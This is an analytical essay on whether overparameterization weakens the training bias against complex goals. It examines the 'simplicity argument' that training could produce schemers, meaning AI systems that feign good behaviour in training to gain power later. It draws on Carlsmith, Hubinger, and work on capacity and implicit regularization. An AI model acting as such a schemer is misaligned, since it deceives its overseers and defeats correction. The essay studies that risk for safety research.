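# Does the Penalty on Complex Goals Weaken as Neural Networks Become More Overparameterized?

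## What has to be judged, and the two answers on offer

A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training as a means to some other, longer-term goal of its own. According to the simplicity argument for scheming, from AI safety research, training could produce schemers because a schemer's goal can be simpler than the goal its developers intended, and training tends to favour simple solutions. If so, the intended goal carries a penalty for its complexity. The neural networks behind current AI systems are very large, and researchers disagree about how size affects that penalty. Some expect it to shrink to almost nothing as networks grow, while others expect it to persist at any size.

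### Networks, training and the choice among solutions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, two neighbouring layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them. Doubling the width of both layers raises this to 40,000 weights, whereas doubling the depth of a network only about doubles its total number of weights.

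Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on the training data. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm takes a small random batch of the data, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, η is the step size and ∇L is the slopes of the loss. Developers often add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if its size keeps the loss down. The update then becomes θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ), where λ sets the strength of the decay.

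A network fits its training data exactly if its outputs match every example, which makes the loss zero. It is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit that data, so the same network can be overparameterized for a thousand examples and far too small for a trillion. An overparameterized network usually has many sets of parameter values with the same lowest loss. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) point out in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* that the training method and its settings therefore have a large influence on which solution training reaches.

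A model with two weights illustrates this. Suppose the model outputs 2a + b, and the only training example has a target output of 2. Many settings give zero loss, including a = 1, b = 0; a = 0, b = 2; and a = 5, b = −8. But gradient descent starting from a = 0, b = 0 always ends at a = 0.8, b = 0.4, because every step moves a twice as far as b. This is the zero-loss setting with the smallest weight norm (the square root of a² + b²). The same is true of linear regression in general, where gradient descent on the squared error reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, a known result cited in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026).

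We can change the architecture without changing the set of functions by writing each weight as a product of several numbers. The result is called a deep linear diagonal network. Earlier work had shown that an idealized, continuous version of training ends near solutions in which most weights are zero, if it starts close to zero. In the example, a would be close to 1 and b close to 0. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extend the analysis to the step-by-step SGD used in practice.

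Both preferences are examples of implicit regularization, a preference among solutions that comes from the architecture and the training method, with no explicit penalty in the loss. "Simple" meant small weights in one case and few weights in the other. Large networks may not follow any rule this neat. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) warns that implicit regularization probably does not always amount to minimizing one simple quantity, and cites research in which several kinds of it act together.

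### The simplicity argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a book-length report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour in training, defines schemers slightly more narrowly, as models that try to do well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, uses "deceptive alignment" for much the same thing. Hubinger starts from the premise that a schemer and a model with the intended goal behave identically during training, since the schemer's whole strategy is to look well-behaved. Developers therefore cannot tell from training behaviour which of the two they have, and to predict which they will get, they have to ask what sort of solution the training process tends to find.

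The argument then runs in three steps.

1. Many goals would motivate scheming. Carlsmith's examples are paperclips, staples and happiness, each over all future time. A system with any of these goals may have reason to perform well now and pursue the goal once it has more power. The intended goal is far more specific.
2. Some of those goals are simpler than the intended one. Hubinger pictures a model as a world model, a procedure for optimizing, and an objective. Any model that performs well needs roughly the same world model and the same procedure, which leaves the objective as the main difference. If developers ask for something more complicated, the objective of a model that really shares their goal has to become more complicated too. The simplest objective that would make a schemer stays as it was.
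3. Training favours simplicity, so among models that perform equally well it is more likely to produce the schemer.

The simplicity argument differs from what Carlsmith calls the counting argument, which concludes, without appealing to simplicity, that training will probably find a schemer because there are so many possible ones. In the simplicity argument, the large number matters only because it gives training a wide choice of goals, including some very simple ones.

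Neither author thinks simplicity alone settles whether training produces schemers. Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but he gives this argument little weight beyond what he already gives to the variety of goals that lead to scheming. He also doubts that a real model stores its goal separately, so that the goal could be changed while everything else stayed fixed. If the extra reasoning that scheming involves needs its own parameters, part of the simplicity advantage disappears. Both authors agree that schemers have a disadvantage in speed, because they have to work out from their long-term goal that they should behave well for now. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage from simplicity. So a strong penalty on complex goals would establish step three, the step that might depend on the size of the network, but it would not by itself establish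 that training produces schemers.

### Two answers about size

One answer is that a large network has so much capacity that the penalty on a complex goal is almost zero. Carlsmith leans toward this answer, and he roughly estimates that the extra complexity would take up a tiny fraction of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. He also sees some reason to think the penalty matters more early in training, when the model has built fewer useful structures and has less capacity to spare.

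The other answer is that the preference for simplicity comes from the training method and the architecture, so it persists however overparameterized the network becomes. Hubinger had already taken this side in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), where he calls it a myth that simplicity will stop mattering as models become more powerful.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple example of a preference for simplicity that persists as a model gains parameters. A polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, is trained to minimize its error on the data plus a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on each coefficient. Because γ is greater than 1, the penalty grows steeply with the power j. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the model will settle on the line because every higher term adds to the penalty without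 reducing the error. The same is true after adding a hundred more terms, even though the polynomial could then represent much wilder curves.

Wilson's example shows that such a preference is possible, but in that example a person chose the penalty and made it steeper for the complicated terms. It is an empirical question whether SGD and a neural network's architecture provide anything comparable. Wilson thinks they do, and lists overparameterization itself as one way to give a model a soft preference for simple solutions.

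Part of the disagreement is about where the penalty comes from in the first place, and there are at least three possibilities.

The penalty on complex goals could come from competition for parameters. A network that uses parameters for a complicated goal cannot also use them to predict or plan better, so its loss is slightly higher than it could be. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity. If it is the only reason, there should be no penalty in a network with spare capacity (parameters it could use for something else without raising the training loss).

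The penalty could also come from explicit weight decay, or from an implicit tendency to keep weights small during training, like the one in the two-weight example. Either would put a complex goal at a disadvantage if it needs more or larger weights than a simple one. Unused parameters elsewhere in the network do not obviously reduce this disadvantage, since the weights that encode the goal still add to the weight norm.

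Alternatively, complex functions could be rare among the possible parameter settings. Polson and Sokolov, in an example that Chicago Booth reports, take the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" generates them with two parameters, a starting point and a step. A cubic equation with four parameters can also generate them. For example, computing (−x³ + 9x² + 23)/11 from each number x gives the next, but continues the sequence with about −19.9 instead of 15. Both rules fit perfectly, but the cubic family spreads its probability over a much larger space of parameter combinations, and only a tiny fraction of that space gives these four numbers. The argument for neural networks is that randomly drawn weights are more likely to implement a simple function than a complex one, and that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities. Hubinger cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues that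 found the two sets of probabilities to be similar.

These possibilities do not exclude one another, but each has its own body of theory, and a result from one may have little bearing on the others. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that theorems about very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training may explain why training converges without explaining how networks learn features. This warning matters for any claim about network size.

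### A price in loss and a choice at equal loss

People often confuse two questions. How much loss is the extra complexity worth? When two solutions have the same loss, which one does training find?

Carlsmith distinguishes two "frames" for why training might favour a schemer's simpler goal. In the first, simplicity matters only because it helps performance: the schemer stores its goal in fewer parameters and uses the rest to get a higher reward (here, a lower loss). In the second, the schemer and a non-schemer perform equally well, and training favours the simpler one anyway. Hubinger illustrates the second frame with an image classifier that is trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well on the training data, but Hubinger says the network always turns out to have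 learned colour.

Hubinger has suggested that the two frames are two ways of looking at the same problem, since one can hold the loss fixed and compare simplicity, or hold simplicity fixed and compare loss. Carlsmith thinks the distinction may matter. He imagines a house buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has other, poorly understood criteria. To predict which house the buyer will choose, Carlsmith would look at prices first.

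The distinction matters for the dispute about size because the two answers conflict less directly than they seem to. If a complex goal doesn't increase a huge network's loss, then the schemer and the model with the intended goal are tied on loss, and even a weak preference for simplicity could decide between them. But a preference that only breaks ties may give way to any real difference in loss, such as one caused by a schemer's extra reasoning. How small a difference counts depends on what Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training*, calls slack, meaning how much underperformance training tolerates.

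Any verdict therefore has to start with how much more complex the intended goal is for a model that already has the relevant concepts. The next questions are whether large networks have spare capacity and how much a single parameter reduces loss. After that, one can work out how the penalty from small weights and the penalty from counting parameter settings each change as a network grows. Measurements come next, first of effective dimension (an estimate of how many directions in parameter space the data determine) across model sizes, and then of which solution networks learn when a simple one and a complex one both fit. The last step is to test the question on goals in language models, where the simplicity argument has to hold if it is to apply to schemers.

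## Measure how much more complex the intended goal is

To estimate the penalty on the intended goal's extra complexity, we need a unit of complexity, and the literature on scheming uses two. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger uses program length, which is how long the algorithm implemented by a network's weights would be if rewritten as ordinary code. Carlsmith often prefers a rougher measure, the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

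Program length is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and its value depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts every length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another. Carlsmith is unsure whether such constants matter here, but they probably do. If the constant is c bits, the gap between two goals can change by up to 2c. An interpreter usually takes thousands of bits, while one of the gaps below is only about 50 bits.

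Counting parameters avoids the choice of language, since the architecture is already given, and a network can actually run short of parameters. But one parameter may contribute to many computations, so it isn't obvious which ones to count, and Carlsmith leaves that question open.

He also warns against calling a hypothesis simpler just because it is more probable beforehand. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more people fit it. If "simple" means that, then "training favours simple goals" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Belrose and Pope (2024) make much the same complaint in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "simple" is another word for "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals sound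 simple to predict which ones training will find.

### What remains after subtracting the shared parts

Hubinger's division of a model into three parts gives a sum:

complexity of the model ≈ complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimization procedure + complexity of the objective

The first two terms are about the same for both models, so they cancel. The extra complexity is then the complexity of the intended objective minus that of the simplest long-term objective that would make a model a schemer. Hubinger compares only the simplest model of each type. This is a fair approximation if the probability that training picks a model falls steeply as the model's complexity rises, which Carlsmith doesn't assume.

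A model can hold the intended goal in two ways, which differ greatly in complexity. The objective might spell out everything the developers want, so that it has the goal's full complexity. Or the objective might be a pointer, meaning whatever makes a concept the model already has serve as its goal. In that case, the world model already includes an account of what the developers want, and the objective amounts to "pursue that". Hubinger calls the first type internally aligned and the second corrigibly aligned. His schemer's objective only has to specify something like "gold coins, over all time".

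Someone at Hubinger's talk asked whether the schemer is the more complex model because it also has to work out what its developers reward. Hubinger said it isn't, because the schemer works this out each time from its world model, which takes extra computation but no extra weights. The same reasoning suggests that the pointer adds little complexity. If any capable model can work out what the developers want, a model with the intended goal can use that same computation and then only has to aim at the result.

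### A million parameters for a concept

Carlsmith first ignores pointers and estimates how many parameters it could take to store the intended goal in full. He reasons that GPT-4 has roughly a trillion parameters and can represent many complex human concepts, including honesty and helpfulness. Suppose that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 of them. Then at most 10 billion parameters cover at least 10,000 concepts, or at most about a million parameters per concept. If the simplest schemer's goal takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the network.

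The inputs are guesses, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. Even if the whole network were devoted to those 10,000 concepts, the cap would be only a ten-thousandth of its capacity. A more serious problem is that the division assumes each parameter belongs to one concept. If each parameter helps to represent a hundred concepts, honesty could involve a hundred times as many parameters as the estimate allows. But the network would still need most of those parameters for other concepts, so dropping honesty would free very few of them.

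The estimate is less informative about network size than it seems. If a share s of the parameters covers N concepts, one concept uses at most s/N of the network, regardless of the total number of parameters. Carlsmith adds that this fraction will be even smaller for larger future models. That follows if a concept takes about the same number of parameters in a larger network, or if larger networks have more concepts, but not if a network ten times as large uses ten times as many parameters for each of the same concepts.

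### Complexity given the world model

The million parameters are also the wrong quantity to compare, as Carlsmith himself says. A schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to look honest, so Carlsmith concludes that schemers can be simpler only in what it takes to point at a concept and use it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues reach the same view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which describes the relevant measure as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". They argue that training favours a schemer over a model with a pointer to the intended goal only if that pointer takes many more bits to describe than a very simple long-term goal.

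The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what developers ask for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats accurate prediction as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, so there might be no penalty for a model trained purely to predict. Carlsmith agrees that some intended goals could be simple, and suggests "get gold coins on the episode" (roughly, within the current training task) as an example. But he doesn't see why predicting the next token should be much simpler than getting reward. The simplicity argument is more worrying for goals like following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way.

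Nobody has measured the complexity of a goal given a world model. There is now a measurement for tasks, in work on how little it takes to adapt a language model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as

C(T_δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

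and C(T_δ | θ) as the same length when the program has free access to a model's weights θ. Access can only lower the number, since a program can always ignore the weights.

They tried this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Without adaptation, their pretrained models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems correctly. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 512 billion bits, so the program was less than a hundred-millionth as long. Even 4,358 bits may overstate what the program had to specify, because the shortest programs mostly just add a prompt, and the script for doing so takes 3,704 bits without any prompt.

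This makes it much more plausible that a model can have a complicated ability and need only a few extra bits to use it. It doesn't show the same for goals, because a prompt that gets a model to solve maths problems doesn't make the model pursue solving them for its own sake. The lengths are also all upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

Higher performance also required a much longer program. To reach 78.4%, about six points more, the same model needed roughly 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many. Similarly, an exact version of the intended goal might take far more bits to specify than a rough one. Hubinger's argument depends on the exact version, because he assumes that training includes tests so varied that any error in the goal eventually leads to a mistake.

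### Fifty bits for a pointer

Carlsmith's second estimate is for the pointer alone. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 (about a quadrillion) concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit string can take 2^50 values, so each concept can have its own 50-bit address, and an efficient scheme needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal's address is about average length and each bit takes one parameter, pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest alternative. Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

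The number of concepts hardly affects the length of the goal's description. The address of one concept takes 14 bits if there are 10,000 concepts, as in the first estimate, and 50 bits if there are a quadrillion. A trillion parameters couldn't store a quadrillion concepts one by one, so most of them would have to be combinations that the model can put together when needed. If the intended goal were a compound of twenty concepts, twenty 50-bit addresses would take 1,000 bits, plus some more to specify how the concepts fit together.

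Efficient encoding is a bigger assumption. Carlsmith shows that a short pointer exists, but nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to find it. Still, even if the network's encoding were a thousand times longer than necessary, the pointer would take only 50,000 of the network's parameters, or one in every 20 million.

One parameter per bit might be too high or too low. A parameter stored with 16 bits could in principle hold more than one bit of an address. But real networks may have nothing like an address. Suppose a network represents each concept as a pattern of activity across a layer of 10,000 units. Making behaviour depend on one such pattern might take a weight for every unit, or 10,000 parameters. That is 200 times Carlsmith's figure, but the network would need the same 10,000 for a simple concept as for a complicated one, so the difference in parameters between the two goals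 could be zero.

Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why complicated concepts should be harder to point at than simple ones. Wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, probably takes more parameters to represent than pleasure does, but once a model has both concepts, "go for that" is the same instruction for either. To get a difference, one has to imagine something like a database that lists concepts in order of complexity. In Carlsmith's example, pleasure takes 23 parameters to represent and sits at location 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 and sits at location 125,355. Written in binary, the first location needs 4 bits and the second 17. Even in this example, which was chosen to make complexity matter, a concept over 400 times as large takes only 13 more bits to point at.

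Carlsmith thinks the argument for schemers is stronger if it ignores how complex concepts are and depends only on how easy they are to use as goals. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634. Many different goals would produce a schemer, so one of them may well be among the first hundred locations. Its address would need at most 7 bits, compared with 14 for the intended goal. This version avoids the wabi-sabi objection, but it removes our only way to guess the size of the gap, because we have no intuitions about which concepts a network can most easily turn into goals.

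The remaining assumption is that the intended goal has an address of average length. A scheme that is efficient on average can still give some concepts very long addresses, and the intended goal could be one of them. But there is reason to expect its address to be short, because efficient codes give short addresses to concepts that come up often, and the intended goal comes up throughout training. Carlsmith points out that if prominence in training makes a goal simpler, the intended goal benefits too, though some prominent schemer's goal may be simpler still. If prominence had no such effect and training strongly favored simplicity, then training on gold coins should produce schemers that want hydrogen if "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and probably few people would expect it.

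Hubinger thinks the pointer is complex for a different reason, which is that there are many nearly right things to point at. A model might aim at whatever a certain computer records, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These agree almost all the time. He compares the problem to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. Whenever the pointer is slightly off, the model eventually does worse on some training example where the difference matters.

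The intended goal need not add many bits of complexity. If the world model already contains a million close variants of that goal as separate concepts, picking out the right one takes about 20 bits. Hubinger's point seems to be mainly about how long training takes to find the right variant, not how complex the finished model is. It would be about complexity if the right variant were missing, because the model would then have to build the concept, and the added complexity could rise toward the million parameters of the first estimate. The size of the difference therefore depends heavily on how good the model's concepts are.

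### Better concepts in larger models

Larger models generally predict better, and part of the reason may be that they represent the world better. If a large model already has a concept of what its developers mean by "helpful", while a small one has only a loose collection of associations, the intended goal would be less complex to specify in the large model because a short pointer to that concept would be enough.

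Vergara-Browne and colleagues report figures that fit this. With a 4,358-bit program, their 32-billion-parameter model did better on the maths problems than the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 did with any program they tried. The smaller model's best score was 67.6%, which took about 5 million bits. This is one pair of models on one task, and the larger model may simply be better at arithmetic.

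The penalty could fall as models grow because they have more spare capacity or because they have better concepts. A network might use all its parameters and still have an excellent concept of what the developers want. If another network has a poor concept despite billions of idle parameters, adding more would give it more room to store a complicated goal but wouldn't make the goal any shorter to specify.

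Training on the intended goal should also improve the concept, whatever the model's size. Before the later stages of training, which included the training data for these maths problems, the smallest of the three models needed a program of around 50 billion bits to reach its best score. After those stages, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to performance.

Growth also has a small effect in the other direction, because a model with more concepts needs longer addresses. Each doubling of the number of concepts adds one bit to an address. So 50 bits would be a tiny share of a ten-trillion-parameter network, but the number of bits might be slightly higher than in a smaller network. The share matters if the penalty comes from competition for parameters, but not if it comes from the prior odds that a difference in bits implies.

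### Whether a goal has a complexity of its own

All of this assumes that a model's goal is separate enough from the rest of the model to have its own complexity. Belrose and Pope think it usually isn't. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is our label for the overall pattern of behaviour. They expect training not to produce a separate slot for goals, because a model that could pursue any goal put into the slot would have to keep information that is useless for its actual goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that networks trained as a whole for a task generally beat systems assembled from separately trained, reusable modules.

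They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In their example, a hospital planner has a language model propose N plans for an operation, uses a trained classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk. Its behaviour depends as much on the proposals as on the classifier. With a very large N, the planner would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as constantly cleaning the surgical room and never operating. We would therefore learn little about such a system by measuring the complexity of "minimize the risk of a lawsuit".

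This is a good objection to Hubinger's subtraction, and Carlsmith partly accepts it. He treats slots, pointers and databases as simplified pictures and asks instead how many existing parameters training has to repurpose before a concept guides behaviour. One can also compare whole networks without dividing them into parts, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues do when they count every bit needed to get a certain behaviour from a model. Asking which network is more complex still makes sense even if "goal" is only a label for behaviour, because a schemer and a model with the intended goal behave differently somewhere.

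The figure of 50 bits no longer holds if a goal is spread over thousands of habits, because changing the goal could then mean changing millions of weights. That might be just as true of turning a model into a schemer as of giving it the intended goal, so without a slot it is no longer clear that the schemer has the simpler network. Belrose and Pope's evidence counts most heavily against a complete separation, in which any goal could go into the slot. A network that reuses some of its concepts as goals, and also has habits, would fall somewhere in between.

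Carlsmith also argues in a footnote that one explanation of why training favours simplicity doesn't apply to goals. The explanation is that the world has simple patterns, so a method that favours simple hypotheses predicts well. But there is no true goal for a simpler one to match more closely (setting aside some views on which moral facts exist). If training favoured simple goals anyway, the preference would be like that of a person who thinks morality has no right answers but still prefers a simple moral theory because simple theories tend to be right about other things.

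People do carry habits over like that, and something similar might happen in training. Weight decay, for example, penalizes a weight the same way whether it helps to encode a fact or a goal. So the footnote removes one reason to expect a bias toward simple goals but leaves the others. Experiments that find a bias toward simple rules about data are weaker evidence about goals than they first appear, unless the bias comes from something that treats all weights alike.

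## Check whether the network has capacity to spare, and what a parameter is worth

When the penalty on a complex goal comes from competition for parameters, the extra 50 parameters for a pointer, or the million for a fully spelled-out concept, matter only if they would be more useful elsewhere in the network. That depends on the training data, and the amount of data differs greatly between a language model's stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with much smaller sets of examples and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. The same network can be far too small to fit its pretraining data and hugely overparameterized for post-training.

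### Pretraining data exceed what the network can store

To compare a network with its data, we need to know how much information a parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* using random data, which contain no patterns to learn. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried exactly 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. If a model has memorized part of a sequence, we can use the model to encode that sequence in fewer bits. The total reduction across the dataset is the amount the model has memorized. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

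The amount of random data the networks memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so most of the extra bits stored no data. Morris and colleagues call this a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data. Their random-data experiments used small networks, with at most 20 million parameters.

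Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarizes work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got about 0.78 bits per parameter. The true figure for a large language model could easily be several times smaller than 3.6.

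Real text is partly predictable, so a network doesn't have to store all of it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and knowing the preceding text lowers it to about 3 for most of training. To fit its training text exactly, a network would have to store those roughly 3 bits for every token.

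The table applies these two figures, 3.6 bits per parameter and 3 bits per token, to three open models. The parameter and token counts come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which gives 20 trillion tokens as a target.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Storage capacity | Unpredictable part of the data | Data ÷ capacity |
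|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 5.8 trillion bits | 99 trillion bits | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 1.0 trillion bits | 96 trillion bits | 94 |
| Solar Open | 103 billion | 20 trillion | 195 | 0.37 trillion bits | 60 trillion bits | 162 |

None of these models is overparameterized for its pretraining data. Even if V4-Pro could use all 16 bits of a 16-bit weight, it could hold only about a quarter of what it would need. Smaller models fall much further short. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists one with 8.2 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or about 4,400 tokens per parameter.

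The Oxford Martin essay finds a close match between GPT-4's weights and its data, at about 3 bits of weights per token. But it counts all the bits used to store the weights, about 30 per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would have had about a third of a bit per token.

All three models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Morris and colleagues measured their constant on networks that use every parameter for every token, so it may not apply to these models.

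The table shows that these networks can't memorize their data, but they could still have idle parameters. A network trained on each passage only once gains nothing by storing its exact wording, unless that wording comes up again. Learning a pattern that the passage shares with the next one does lower the loss there, and nobody knows how many bits of such patterns 33 trillion tokens contain.

Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew beyond that point, the models memorized less and began to learn general patterns, and their loss on new text fell. The researchers suggest that a model without enough capacity for each example has to let examples share information. This is good evidence that competition for parameters can push training towards simpler solutions. It also suggests that this particular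 push is absent when a network has capacity to spare.

### Post-training uses a tiny part of the network

In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a reward, and the reward may only record whether it succeeded. Such a reward carries at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In a run described in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an 8-billion-parameter model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits of feedback. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 90,000 times as much.

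The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL to reason, gives 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. About 1.5 million parameters could store that many bits. Thinking Machines also found that using RL to train only a small add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as using it to train the whole model.

Some kinds of post-training supply more information. Developers can give partial credit, and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) provides a target for every token. DeepSeek-AI trained specialist versions of V4 and then trained a single model to match their output probabilities token by token. But even at 10 bits per token, filling V4-Pro's estimated capacity would take more than 500 billion tokens.

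Feedback can still change behaviour a lot even when it carries few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of RL puzzling for this reason. One possible explanation is that pretraining has already built the abilities and RL only has to select among them. This fits the finding by Vergara-Browne and colleagues that very short programs were enough to adapt pretrained models.

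Something similar may be true of goals. Specifying a million-parameter concept could take up to 3.6 million bits, more than ten times the feedback in the mathematics run. A 50-bit pointer to an existing concept would fit easily. So if RL gives a model the intended goal, it probably does so using a concept the model already has. The amount of feedback sets this limit, and a larger network doesn't change it.

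The network also has capacity to spare at this stage because the loss in a mathematics run depends only on mathematics. Parameters that hold facts about Ming dynasty politics are probably useless for reducing that loss, so training could overwrite them without increasing it. Developers can prevent this by mixing in older data or penalizing changes to the model's output, but this restores some of the competition for parameters.

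A model with billions of parameters is therefore heavily overparameterized for most RL, and a model with a trillion parameters is even more so. If competition for parameters were the only source of simplicity pressure, post-training would barely penalize a complex goal at either size. Most of the remaining competition for parameters happens in pretraining.

### Whether the capacity is really idle

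Network layers seem to represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it may represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

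Overlapping directions interfere, because activity along one looks like weak activity along the others. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, which is about 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 units and 0.0001 in a layer of 10,000. A wider layer can therefore hold the same features with less interference, or hold more features.

Superposition is evidence against large amounts of idle capacity in pretraining, because features would not have to overlap if the network had unused directions. Dropping one concept would slightly reduce interference for the other features in the layer, though the reduction is smaller in wider layers.

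Researchers have also looked for idle capacity by damaging the weights. Quantization rounds each weight to fewer bits, usually to make a model cheaper to run. If much of the weights' precision is idle, rounding should do little harm. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded the weights. They modelled the resulting rise in loss as

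rise in loss = C × (D^u / N^v) × e^(−P/w)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits left per weight, and C, u, v and w are fitted constants. The values of u and v came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. For a given amount of data, larger models lost less. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model compresses more information into its weights as it trains on more data, so disturbing the weights does more harm.

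*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in the Pythia models. The damage from quantization grew as D^0.53, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times as many tokens meant about 3.4 times the damage. On this reading, a large model trained on little data has precision to spare, and further training uses it up.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) casts doubt on that reading. The researchers tracked open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose quickly at first, then stayed almost level for trillions of tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers began to reduce the learning rate (the step size) near the end. The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets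 from 12 to 100 billion tokens, and found similar damage in every case once the learning rate had come down. They argue that the earlier studies confused the effect of more data with that of the learning-rate schedule.

I would therefore rely little on quantization to measure how full a network is. Quantization and the small gain that Morris and colleagues got from doubling the precision both show fairly clearly that many of the bits in each weight are unused. But the network may still need a weight that works just as well at 4 bits as at 16.

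Larger models reach a lower loss on the same data, which is the simplest evidence that parameters don't go unused in pretraining. If a network had plenty of spare parameters, adding more wouldn't help. We can measure what a parameter is worth by how much the loss falls as we add more.

### The price of a parameter

Carlsmith's argument about competition for parameters depends on how much one parameter lowers the loss. Suppose two networks have the same size and abilities, but one has a goal that needs k fewer parameters. If training uses those k parameters to predict text, that network's loss is lower by about k times this amount.

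A scaling law gives an estimate of that value. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one in 2022, in the work that produced the language model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training. E is the part that no amount of scale removes, the middle term is the cost of having only N parameters, and the last term is the cost of having only D tokens. The capacity price is the rise in loss from taking one parameter away, which is the slope of the middle term:

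capacity price = αA / N^(α+1)

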